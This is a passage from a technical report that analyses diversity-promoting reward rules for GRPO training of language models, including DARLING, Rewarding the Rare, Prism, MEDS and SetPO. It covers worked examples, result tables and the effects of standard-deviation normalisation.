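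A language-model judge avoids such conflicts by sorting the whole group at once. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge reads the problem and all eight solutions, then groups the solutions by overall strategy. This method uses by far the most compute. Solutions from Qwen3-8B can run to 20,480 tokens each, so one query can contain about 164,000 tokens. The paper also prints prompts for two further model calls, which turn the judge's prose into a list of cluster numbers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes when methods overlap.

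### Three rules for rewarding rarity

Let s be the size of a response's cluster and n the size of the group.

- DARLING multiplies the quality score by (n − s)/(n − 1), the share of the other responses that lie outside the response's cluster.
- *Rewarding the Rare* multiplies the GRPO advantage by 1/s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO.
- Mishra's method, called Prism, uses exp(−v/v̄), where v is a smoothed count of visits to the response's region and v̄ is the average count over all regions. It multiplies a difficulty score by 1 plus five times this number.

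The wallet group's values in the Prism column are for the case where there are only three regions and their smoothed counts have settled at 5, 2 and 1.

| Cluster | DARLING | 1/s^α, α = 1 | 1/s^α, α = 0.5 | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces (5) | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leather brands (2) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Craft market (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The two rules rank the clusters in the same order, but DARLING multiplies the quality score, while *Rewarding the Rare* multiplies the GRPO advantage. Suppose all eight responses have a quality score of 1. DARLING subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.18 for each marketplace, +0.25 for each leather brand and +0.39 for the craft market. Under *Rewarding the Rare*, every advantage is zero before the weighting and stays zero afterwards. That rule therefore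 has no effect on a problem that the model always solves, even if the model always uses the same method.

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem, and the five common responses are wrong while the other three are right. GRPO gives each wrong response −0.77 and each right one +1.29. With α = 1, the weights change these to −0.15 for each wrong response, +0.65 for each of the pair and +1.29 for the single response. The rare correct strategy gets the largest push, as intended. But the weight also shrinks the penalty for the common mistake to a fifth, whereas a unique mistake would keep its full penalty. Hu and colleagues note only that wrong responses are still penalised whatever their weight. They allow any α from 0 to 1 but do not state in their main text which value they used in training.

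Prism's counts change slowly. After each batch, a region's count becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the number of new texts in that region. All counts start at 1, so in the first batch every region gets the same bonus of exp(−1), or 0.37. A single batch that put 5, 2 and 1 texts in three regions would move their bonuses only to 0.360, 0.370 and 0.374. The differences in the table would appear only if the model kept producing the same split, or if batches were much larger.

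Several other published rules are similar. Sun and colleagues reduce a question's reward in proportion to its cluster's share of the batch. With a penalty weight of 1, the factors for the wallet group would be 3/8, 6/8 and 7/8, which are DARLING's scores times 7/8. For image generation, *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a multiple of √(n/s) to the quality score. This term depends on s in the same way as 1/s^α with α = 0.5, but because it is added to the score, it still distinguishes images of equal quality.

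### DARLING's results

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The models wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored their quality.

The main diversity test was NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts that invite varied answers. Li and colleagues describe a set of 1,100 prompts, and Albalak and colleagues used 100 of them in the DGRPO experiment. The model answers each prompt several times, a classifier groups equivalent answers, and the score is the average number of groups. A reward model can also rate the quality of the answers, but Li and colleagues relied mainly on the count because models can learn to exploit reward models. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is adjusted for length.

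| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, no division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DARLING, with division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

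On the 8B model, DARLING recovered all the diversity that GRPO had removed and also had a higher win rate. "Division" in the table refers to dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which DARLING leaves out. Dropping the division raised GRPO's win rate by 3.8 points, so the diversity score accounts for only about 2.6 of the 6.4 points between GRPO and DARLING. It barely raised GRPO's number of distinct answers, but it raised DARLING's from 3.35 to 5.49.

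Li and colleagues also tried replacing the clusters with a simpler measure of difference, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response. The win rate was 53.8%, close to DARLING's, but the model gave fewer distinct answers (3.59).

The NoveltyBench count is not an independent check on DARLING. The benchmark's classifier and DARLING's were trained on the same human labels, so they may share errors, and training may have rewarded differences that both wrongly classify as new ideas. The printed examples suggest one way this could happen. The wallet prompt asks for a single suggestion without the thought process, but DARLING's four answers each add several reasons. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, but they are the same answer for someone who wants another shop. In the earlier experiment by Albalak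 and colleagues, DARLING also barely changed the number of distinct answers.

In mathematics, correctness doesn't depend on a diversity classifier. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
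| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | None | 19.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

DARLING beat GRPO on all four sets with both models, and the gain was much larger at 128 attempts than at one. This would be expected if the model kept using more methods, but pass@128 can also rise because a single method succeeds on more problems. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so the 4B model's largest gain, from 26.7% to 39.2% on HMMT, is about four problems. The 14B model's pass@1 gains across the four sets average 3.9 points, but the paper's text gives 1.9.

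### Rare solution strategies

Hu and colleagues tested whether a judge's clusters can preserve different ways of solving a problem. They trained separately on mathematics, physics and medical diagnosis, with eight solutions per problem. Besides pass@k itself, they report its average over all values of k from 1 to K, which is higher for a model that keeps finding new correct answers as it makes more attempts. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B with K = 64:

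| Test | Untrained | GRPO | *Rewarding the Rare* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on AIME, but adding the rarity weights more than reversed the loss. The gain was small in medicine, where all three models quickly approached a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, the trained and untrained models tied at 0.291 at K = 256. The weights also helped Qwen3-8B, raising its score on the same exam at K = 64 from 0.190 with GRPO to 0.217. The best of the other exploration methods, which concentrates training on tokens where the model is uncertain, reached 0.205.

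Hu and colleagues also examined 20 difficult AIME problems by hand, because a higher pass@k doesn't measure which methods the model used. For each problem, they collected human solutions, merged those with the same core idea, and checked which ideas appeared in the model's correct solutions across 32 attempts. The trained and untrained models covered the same share of ideas on 16 problems, and the trained model covered more on the other four. On one geometry problem, it used all five human approaches, compared with two before training. On a counting problem, it used three of the four, compared with one before training.

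This is unusually direct evidence of new methods, but it comes from only four problems. It also compares the trained model only with the untrained one, not with the GRPO model. Some of the new approaches may therefore have appeared because training made the model better at mathematics, and ordinary GRPO might have produced them too.

### Fixed regions for generated questions

Prism rewards rarity in training questions. One copy of a model, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and another, the solver, learns from them. The questioner may find one type of problem that earns a high reward and keep writing it. R-Zero, the method that Prism modifies, already penalises questions that share wording, but its questioner still wrote 951 questions in a single region. Most were variations on finding the smallest n for which one polynomial divides another.

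Prism's difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's attempts agree on an answer. When agreement is below 50% or above 90%, the score is zero and the question earns no reward. With the region counts from the earlier example, a question with 75% agreement earns 1.77 in the common region and 4.44 in the rarest region. A question with 50% agreement has a difficulty score of only 0.375, so it earns 1.66 even in the rarest region.

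| Questioner | Regions used, out of 128 | Questions in the ten largest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

The spread improved greatly, but Mishra measured it with the same embedding model and regions that the reward used. Solver accuracy is a more independent test. Prism scored highest on six of seven mathematics benchmarks, including AMC, where it scored 61.3% compared with 57.3% for R-Zero. On AIME 2025 it scored 12.9%, well below the 19.1% scored by SPICE, which builds its questions from retrieved documents.

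Prism also starts each new questioner from the latest solver, so these gains do not come from the rarity reward alone. On MATH-500, adding only the reward raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5%, and adding both changes raised it to 81.0%. With the new starting point, accuracy was 79.1% without a bonus, 78.3% with a bonus weight of 1, 81.0% with 5 and 78.8% with 8. There is no obvious reason why a weak bonus should do worse than none, so random variation between runs may be nearly as large as the claimed effect.

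### Memory across training steps

A group of eight responses shows only what the model does at one moment. If the model gave eight leather brands yesterday and gives eight marketplaces today, a group-based reward treats both groups as equally repetitive. Prism's visit counts carry over from one step to the next and decay slowly. The questioner trains for six steps in each of four rounds, and after those 24 updates the first batch still has about 79% of its original weight.

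MEDS, the method in *The Past Is Not Past*, keeps a separate memory for each prompt and uses it to discourage repeated mistakes. It doesn't need an embedding model. At the first token of the final answer, it records that token's raw score, or logit, in each of the last 14 layers of the language model. It scales these 14 numbers to length 1, stores them and clusters the memory with HDBSCAN. A response in a cluster of size s then loses

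min(α · ln(s + 1), β)

from its reward. For two of the three models, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, so clusters of two, five and seven bring penalties of 0.11, 0.18 and 0.20. The penalty reaches its limit at seven responses. The third model has the same limit, because both constants are five times smaller. Since the model writes 16 responses each time it sees a prompt, a common mistake can reach this limit in one visit, after which further repetition adds nothing.

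The paper is inconsistent about which responses MEDS adjusts. Its theory concerns repeated errors, and its description of the experiments restricts the memory to incorrect responses. The method section, however, stores all past responses, and its formula has no condition on correctness, so taken literally it would also penalise a correct solution for being common. The stated aim and the experimental setup both suggest that MEDS penalises only wrong responses. If so, it gives no direct bonus to a rare correct method. It also increases the penalty for common mistakes, which is the opposite of what *Rewarding the Rare* does.

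Liu and colleagues built MEDS on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, DAPO | pass@1, MEDS | pass@128, DAPO | pass@128, MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 52.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 66.7% | 80.2% | 84.6% |

Training took roughly 6% to 9% longer than with DAPO. As a control, Liu and colleagues put all of a prompt's stored responses into one cluster, which removes information about the type of mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 55.1% and 82.6%, slightly below DAPO, so separating the responses into clusters seems to help.

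The MEDS clusters match types of mistake only loosely. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted 800 wrong responses into 11 categories of error, and Liu and colleagues checked how often the clusters matched these categories on whether two responses belonged together. They matched for 61.2% of pairs. Putting all the responses in a single cluster matched for 45.2%, which implies that the categories separated the other 54.8% or so. Putting every response in its own cluster would therefore have matched for about 54.8% of pairs, only six points below MEDS.

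Other methods compare new responses with past ones. *ExTra* (2026) stores embeddings of past responses for each prompt and gives a novelty bonus only to correct responses. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests a bonus that doesn't use clusters. The bonus is the average cosine distance to the 16 nearest of the 4,096 most recent correct responses. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with this bonus, compared with 45.6% for DAPO and 47.3% for DAPO with four times as many steps. The best novelty measure in that comparison, random network distillation, reached 48.9%. It trains one network to match the outputs of another with fixed random weights, and treats inputs as new when the first network fails to match the second.

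### Distance from a cluster's own centre

Every response in a cluster gets the same rarity score, but a bonus for distance from the cluster's centre can distinguish between them, as with Amazon and eBay in the wallet group. If the three "Amazon" embeddings are identical, the two "eBay" embeddings are identical, and the cosine distance between the shops is 0.1, the squared distances to the centre are 0.032 for Amazon and 0.072 for eBay, so eBay, the less common shop, gets more than twice the bonus. The bonus is useful when a cluster is broad enough to contain several ideas.

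The same bonus favours responses that do not belong in the cluster. Suppose five embeddings lie in a plane at −10°, −5°, 0°, 5° and 30°, and the last is a misassigned response of another kind. Their centre points at about 4°. The misassigned response is at a cosine distance of 0.102 from the centre, and the next furthest is at 0.029. If the code rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1, as PPR-GDE does, the misassigned response gets the full bonus. A rambling or unusually short response can get it for the same reason.

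The bonus also favours large clusters over small ones. The craft market is alone in its cluster, so it is its own centre and gets no bonus. Fossil and Coach are equally far from the midpoint between them, so they get the same bonus. At a mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.1, the earlier formula for a group's spread gives an average squared distance from the centre of 0.08 in a cluster of five and 0.05 in a cluster of two. If a trainer added the rescaled bonus to DARLING's rarity score with a weight of 0.6, the outermost marketplace would score 0.43 + 0.6 = 1.03, more than the craft market's 1.00.

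Closeness to the centre is useful when the aim is to find typical examples. *DISCOVER* (2026) groups training prompts by the direction of their embeddings and prefers those near a cluster's centre in a dense area. To avoid near-copies, it then excludes any prompt whose cosine similarity with one already chosen is above 0.85.

No published language-model reward appears to combine cluster rarity, distance from a cluster's centre and angular spread. The closest match is *S²-RL* (2026), a method for generating training images. It gives larger bonuses to rarely visited regions, much as Prism does, and also rewards diversity of features within a class. Creative Priming, the main method of Albalak and colleagues, multiplies the average distance among one set of responses by their average distance from other sets. It groups responses by the creative hint they share, so it involves no clustering.

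Combining all three would also count some differences twice. When embeddings and centres have length 1, the distance from a response to a centre depends only on the angle between them. Including that angle as a third term would change how steeply the reward rises with distance but add no information about the response.

### Too few or too many clusters

The number of clusters can determine whether a response gains or loses probability. The table shows the advantage that DARLING's rule gives each of the eight wallet responses, all of which have a quality score of 1.

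| Clusters | Amazon (3) | eBay (2) | Fossil, Coach | Craft market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two: online, local | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.75 |
| Three: type of shop | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| Five: name of shop | −0.14 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Eight: exact wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fossil becomes less likely with two clusters and more likely with three or five. With two, the craft market alone receives half of the group's total reward. With five, eBay is no longer penalised along with Amazon.

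The two extremes give the same advantages here, but they differ when quality varies. With eight clusters, every diversity score is 1, so the reward equals the quality score and the model trains as if there were no diversity reward. With one cluster, every diversity score is 0. Because DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, every reward is also 0, and the model learns nothing from the group even if some responses are much better than others.

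This level of detail depends on the number of centres in k-means and on the distance threshold in agglomerative clustering. Mishra's 128 k-means centres cover about 12,500 problems, or roughly 98 each, so two quite different geometry problems can share a region.

When a judge or classifier compares solutions, the labelling instructions determine how fine the distinctions are, and the two mathematics methods define a strategy differently. *Rewarding the Rare* tells its judge to ignore differences in sub-steps. DARLING's labelling prompt counts two solutions as different if they differ in an important intermediate step, even when they share a general approach. Two proofs by induction that use different key steps could therefore form one cluster in *Rewarding the Rare* and two in DARLING. If they were the only correct solutions in a group, the first method would halve their weights at α = 1,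 and the second would treat each as a distinct solution.

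## Giving each response credit, and where training settles

Measures such as the mean pairwise distance, the determinant and the Vendi score describe a whole group of responses, but GRPO needs a reward for each response. The simplest approach, giving every response the same bonus for its group's diversity, has no effect under GRPO.

### Why a shared bonus disappears

Let D be the diversity of a group and λ the weight on it. Each reward becomes rᵢ + λD and the group's average becomes r̄ + λD, so

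(rᵢ + λD) − (r̄ + λD) = rᵢ − r̄

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation either. In the wallet group with three "Amazon" responses and one "Fossil", a shared bonus of 0.5 goes to all four responses, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it from all four. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *G2RPO* that GRPO ignores any bonus that is the same for every mode.

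A trainer can get around this by splitting the group's diversity among its responses, or by comparing several groups for the same prompt.

### Leave-one-out credit

The leave-one-out credit of a response is the diversity that the group would lose without it:

sᵢ = D − D₋ᵢ

where D₋ᵢ is the diversity of the other n − 1 responses. Suppose D is the mean pairwise cosine distance. A group of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so their distances add up to n(n − 1)D/2. Response i belongs to n − 1 of those pairs, which contribute (n − 1)dᵢ, where dᵢ is its average distance from the others. Removing it leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs, with an average distance of

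D₋ᵢ = (nD − 2dᵢ)/(n − 2)

Subtracting this from D gives

sᵢ = (2/(n − 2)) · (dᵢ − D)

Within one group, the credit is therefore dᵢ minus a constant, with the result multiplied by a positive constant. The squared distance to the centre has the same form, so the distance-to-centre bonus is a kind of leave-one-out credit.

In the wallet group, D is 0.5, with "Fossil" at a cosine distance of 1 from "Amazon". D would be 0 without "Fossil" and 0.67 without one "Amazon", so the credits are +0.5 for "Fossil" and −0.17 for each "Amazon".

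These credits always add up to zero. Four responses at equal distances from one another each get a credit of 0, as do four copies of the same response. The credit can therefore favour one response over another in the same group, but not a varied group over a repetitive one.

Small changes to the rule can have odd effects. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite worked solutions. They compute credit only among rewrites that pass a correctness check, replace negative credits with zero, and define the diversity of a single response as zero. If two rewrites pass, each one's credit is the full distance between them, but if three pass and are equally far apart, each one's credit is zero.

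### Adding the credit to the advantage

Fu and colleagues apply leave-one-out credit to agents, crediting each complete attempt at a task instead of each response. Their method, TJPO, compares attempts by the distances between their descriptors, not between text embeddings. The trainer chooses the descriptor, such as the share of an agent's moves that go to each location. TJPO standardises the credits within each group of eight attempts and adds them, weighted by λ, to the ordinary advantage.

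The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The baseline, GiGPO, is a version of GRPO for multi-step agents. Diversity in the table is the average distance between the location descriptors of successful attempts.

| Weight λ | Success | Location diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GiGPO) | 91.6% | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 |
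| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 |

One task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The baseline took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while TJPO, with λ at 0.3, split its attempts among three routes. All 16 attempts succeeded. A descriptor based on types of action raised the diversity of actions from 0.050 to 0.078 but lowered success to 86.8%. The same descriptor kept success at 91.6% when a determinant replaced the mean distance. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

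Fu and colleagues also tested whether the extra routes were useful. They selected 15 tasks that an agent can complete from either of two kinds of location, then told the agent to avoid one kind or made that kind unavailable. Success rose from 77.1% to 85.4% when the agent was told to avoid one kind, and from 77.9% to 85.4% when one kind was unavailable. On the unchanged tasks, success fell slightly, from 99.2% to 97.5%. The sample is small, but the test measures a practical benefit that doesn't depend on the diversity score.

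Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, a different team from DARLING's, use text embeddings and a curved measure of diversity. Let mᵢ be a response's average similarity to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity of the group is

D = average over i of −log(1 + mᵢ)

and the leave-one-out credit follows from this D as before. Li and colleagues prove that a response's credit falls whenever its similarity to any other response rises. SetPO adds λsᵢ to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the quality scores, and does not standardise the credit itself.

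For the wallet group, with a similarity of 1 between copies and 0 between the shops, the credits are +0.31 for "Fossil" and −0.11 for each "Amazon". Li and colleagues contrast SetPO with methods based on pairs of responses, but the difference can be slight. The logarithm is almost a straight line near a similarity of 1, so SetPO's credit for closely similar responses is about half the ordinary leave-one-out credit.

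SetPO was tested by adding it to GRPO and two of its variants, and training two Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K with six responses per problem. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base method | 1.5B model, without → with SetPO | 7B model, without → with SetPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.4 → 46.7 | 47.2 → 52.8 |
| GSPO | 43.2 → 45.2 | 48.4 → 51.1 |
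| DAPO | 44.7 → 46.7 | 51.7 → 53.8 |

The averages cover five random seeds, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. However, the table wrongly gives the 7B model's gain on AIME24 with GRPO as 8.2 points, when the rise from 15.4% to 21.6% is 6.2 points. In a conference poster, Li and colleagues put the extra training time below 10%.

A second experiment counted different correct answers directly. In the Countdown task, a model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, and there are often several solutions. With seven responses per prompt in training, SetPO raised the number of problems for which Qwen2.5-3B found at least two different solutions from 351 to 415. On those problems, the average number of solutions rose from 2.3 to 3.5. This count doesn't depend on embeddings, but it could overstate variety if expressions such as 3 + 5 and 5 +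 3 count as different.

### Comparing whole groups

A bonus shared by a whole group still affects training if the training code compares several groups for the same prompt. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with SGRPO, a method for models that generate molecules and proteins. SGRPO samples M groups of K candidates, scores the diversity of each group, and subtracts the average reward over all M × K candidates from each candidate's reward.

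Suppose one group of wallet responses contains three "Amazon" responses and one "Fossil", with a diversity of 0.5, and another contains four "Amazon" responses, with a diversity of 0. If only diversity counts, subtracting the overall average of 0.25 gives every response in the mixed group +0.25 and every response in the uniform group −0.25. The bonus no longer vanishes, but the three "Amazon" responses in the mixed group get the same reward as "Fossil" because they share its group.

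SGRPO reduces this problem by redistributing each group's reward. In a group with above-average diversity, most of the extra reward goes to the members with high leave-one-out credit. In a group with below-average diversity, most of the penalty goes to those with low credit. The rule is a softmax over the standardised credits. With a softmax temperature of 1, the centred rewards in the example become:

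| Response | Shared group reward | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Fossil" | +0.25 | +1.29 |
| "Amazon" in the mixed group (each) | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| "Amazon" in the uniform group (each) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Ye and colleagues prove that the shared version follows the exact gradient of expected group diversity, up to a constant factor. Redistribution adds a bias, so the full method doesn't maximise expected group diversity exactly. In their ablation on small molecules, the shared version beat plain GRPO, and the full method did better still.

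The comparison used samples from each model at a range of settings, such as different temperatures. The score is how far each model's best setting was from perfect quality and perfect diversity, both on scales from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Task | GRPO | SGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| Small molecules that fit a protein pocket | 0.746 | 0.380 |
| Proteins | 0.652 | 0.354 |

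On the first task, a rival method that trains on diverse batches was almost as good, at 0.258. SGRPO's advantage was much larger on the other two tasks. SGRPO measures diversity with chemical fingerprints or edit distance, so these results don't show how well it would work with text embeddings. It used between 96 and 512 candidates per condition, though in a test with small molecules, groups of only four beat GRPO with the same total number of candidates.

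### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Suppose every response in a group has the same quality score q, and the reward is q + w · bᵢ, where bᵢ is the diversity bonus and w its weight. The average reward is q + w · b̄, and the standard deviation is w · std(b). GRPO's advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = w(bᵢ − b̄) / (w · std(b)) = (bᵢ − b̄)/std(b)

The weight cancels. A trainer who reduces w from 0.1 to 0.001 to make diversity less important changes nothing in such a group.

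The size of the differences cancels too. Suppose three responses are "Amazon" and the fourth is "Amazon.com", at a cosine distance of 0.01. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the fourth had named another shop. Most GRPO code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is usually far too small to prevent this.

The weight on the diversity bonus matters again when the responses differ in quality. If four responses have quality scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and one of the good ones gets a bonus of 0.01, its advantage is only 0.02 higher than those of the other two good ones. If all four scores are 1, the same bonus makes its advantage 2.31 higher than the others, a hundred times as much.

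When every response in a group is correct, diversity determines the entire update. Such groups become more common as training succeeds. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct responses, and at 99% the share is 92%. Diversity also determines the entire update when every response is wrong, and the bonus can then only favour the most unusual error.

Wang and colleagues, whose multi-role training rewards varied wording, present this as a benefit, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from groups with equal accuracy scores. But the main thing it learns from them is to vary its wording. Adding the diversity reward raised an 8B Llama model's average accuracy over six tests by 1.3 points compared with plain GRPO after the same fine-tuning. A 7B Qwen model's average fell by 0.2 points, with losses of about 2.5 points each on ethics and common-sense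 questions.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the noise in GRPO's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards in the group. In DARLING's experiments, division likewise did harm when rewards were dense and noisy, as a diversity bonus from embeddings is, but made little difference when they were sparse and exact.

### Remedies

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the standard deviation as the main point on which these three methods differ. The table compares four ways to handle it when the reward includes diversity, using two groups of four responses with equal quality. In one group the odd response names another shop, at a distance of 1, and in the other it only changes the wording, at a distance of 0.01. The table gives the odd response's advantage with a diversity weight of 0.1.

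| Rule | Another shop | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the combined reward | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| No division | +0.05 | +0.0005 |
| Standardise the bonus separately, then apply the weight | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Add SetPO's credit after normalising quality | +0.03 | +0.0003 |

Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO and DARLING do, preserves both the weight and the size of the difference, but it can hurt training when rewards have different scales. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, the rate was 0%, averaged over five runs.

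GDPO addresses this by normalising each reward separately before adding them, which raised the figure to 81%. TJPO treats its diversity credit in much the same way. The weight then caps the influence of diversity, as intended, but a change of wording still counts as much as a change of shop. This is less of a problem for TJPO, whose descriptors differ only when the agent does something different. With text embeddings, SetPO's approach seems safer because it gives near-copies almost no credit.

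A minimum standard deviation can also help if it is about as large as a meaningful difference. If a trainer standardised the bonus separately with a minimum of 0.05, the "Amazon.com" response would get +0.01 instead of +0.17. TJPO's minimum of 0.000001 only prevents division by zero. PPR-GDE's rule of giving no bonus when all distances are nearly equal has a similar purpose.

DAPO discards groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. This removes the problem for checker-based rewards, but it also prevents a diversity bonus from preserving several methods on questions the model always answers correctly.

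### Which mixes of modes are stable

Credit rules determine each update, but their long-run effect depends on the mix of modes at which the updates cancel out. The two calculations below are this report's own and are simplified. They ignore the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and they assume that a mode gains probability when its reward is above the model's average and loses it when below.

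Suppose a model has three equally good modes whose embeddings lie in a plane at −60°, 0° and 60°. The bonus is 1 − z · m, the average cosine distance from a response to the model's responses. Under GRPO, this works like the squared distance to the centre. If each mode has a probability of one third, the centre m is (0.67, 0). The middle mode gets a bonus of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and each outer mode gets 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so the middle mode loses probability.

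Becoming rare doesn't save it. If the middle mode has probability p and the outer modes share the rest equally, the rewards are

middle: (1 − p)/2  outer: (3 − p)/4

The outer modes lead by (1 + p)/4, which is positive for every p, so the middle mode dies out and the outer modes settle at one half each. The diversity score, which is the spread 1 − ‖m‖², rises from 0.56 to 0.75 even though the model has lost one of its three modes.

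Higher quality can keep the middle mode from disappearing. When the middle mode is almost gone, the outer modes lead by w/4, where w is the weight of the bonus, so the middle mode survives only if its quality score exceeds theirs by more than w/4. If its quality advantage is 0.375w, for example, it settles at a probability of one half.

Cluster-based rewards behave differently because they ignore the distances between modes. Under DARLING's rule, which multiplies quality by the share of other responses outside one's own cluster, mode k earns r_k(1 − p_k) on average. At a stable mix, all surviving modes earn the same amount c:

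r_k(1 − p_k) = c, so p_k = 1 − c/r_k

If a mode rises above its stable share, its reward falls below c and its probability drops again. Equally good modes, including the middle one, therefore settle at equal shares.

With quality scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probabilities must add up to 1, which gives c = 2/(1/1 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.5), or about 0.486. The shares are about 51%, 46% and 3%. With the quality score alone, the best mode would end up with all the probability, so the rule helps the second mode much more than the third. If the third mode's quality were below 0.474, which is the reward the other two would each get without it, its share would fall to zero.

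The threshold rises as the number of good modes grows. Ten modes with a quality score of 1 settle at 10% each and receive a reward of 0.9, so an eleventh mode with a score of 0.85 would disappear. Training would then lose a useful answer that is only slightly worse than the rest, even though the rule is meant to protect variety. Even a mode above the threshold may be hard to keep. A mode with a probability of 3% appears in only about one in five groups of eight responses, and training can't reinforce it in the others.

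### How probability moves among correct modes

The simple growth rule above keeps the ratio between two modes fixed when their rewards are equal. Rad and colleagues use a more detailed model, similar to that of Sinha and colleagues, in which training adjusts the underlying score (logit) of each mode by its probability times its advantage. Let y_k be the share of the correct responses that belong to mode k. Under ordinary GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1, this share changes at a rate proportional to

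y_k · (y_k − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.38. Only the first mode's share is above that, so it grows while the other two shrink. Rad and colleagues prove that the largest mode stays the largest and eventually takes the whole share, unless it is exactly tied with another at the start. In practice, a training run can end before the collapse is complete.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that random sampling can lead a model to favor one of several equally likely correct answers. While some answers are still wrong, a correct answer that happens to be sampled more often than the others in a batch gets a larger update, which makes it more common in the next batch. In the paper's small simulation, GRPO started with equal probabilities for three correct outputs and still converged on an arbitrary one.

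In this more detailed model, the updates cancel at the same mixes as in the two calculations above, but training reaches those mixes at a different speed. Near a stable mix, a mode with a probability of 1% recovers roughly a hundred times more slowly than under the simple rule.

G2RPO counters the drift by adding a bonus to the normalised advantage of each correct response:

λ · (1/(K · y_k) − 1)

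where K is the number of correct modes in the group. With λ at 1.5, the bonuses for shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are −0.5, +0.17 and +1.0. In the idealised model, a strong enough bonus reverses the drift exactly and makes equal shares stable, wherever the modes lie in embedding space. Spreading the correct responses over more modes also slows the removal of wrong answers in this model, so G2RPO adds a compensating penalty to wrong responses.

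The bonus grows very large for rare clusters. If all 16 responses in a group are correct and 15 are placed in one cluster, the remaining response gets +10.5. The largest possible advantage under GRPO in a group of that size is 3.9. A single clustering mistake could therefore dominate the update. GRPO's clipping limits the effect, and Rad and colleagues suggest capping the bonus. They report that training was stable with groups of 16.

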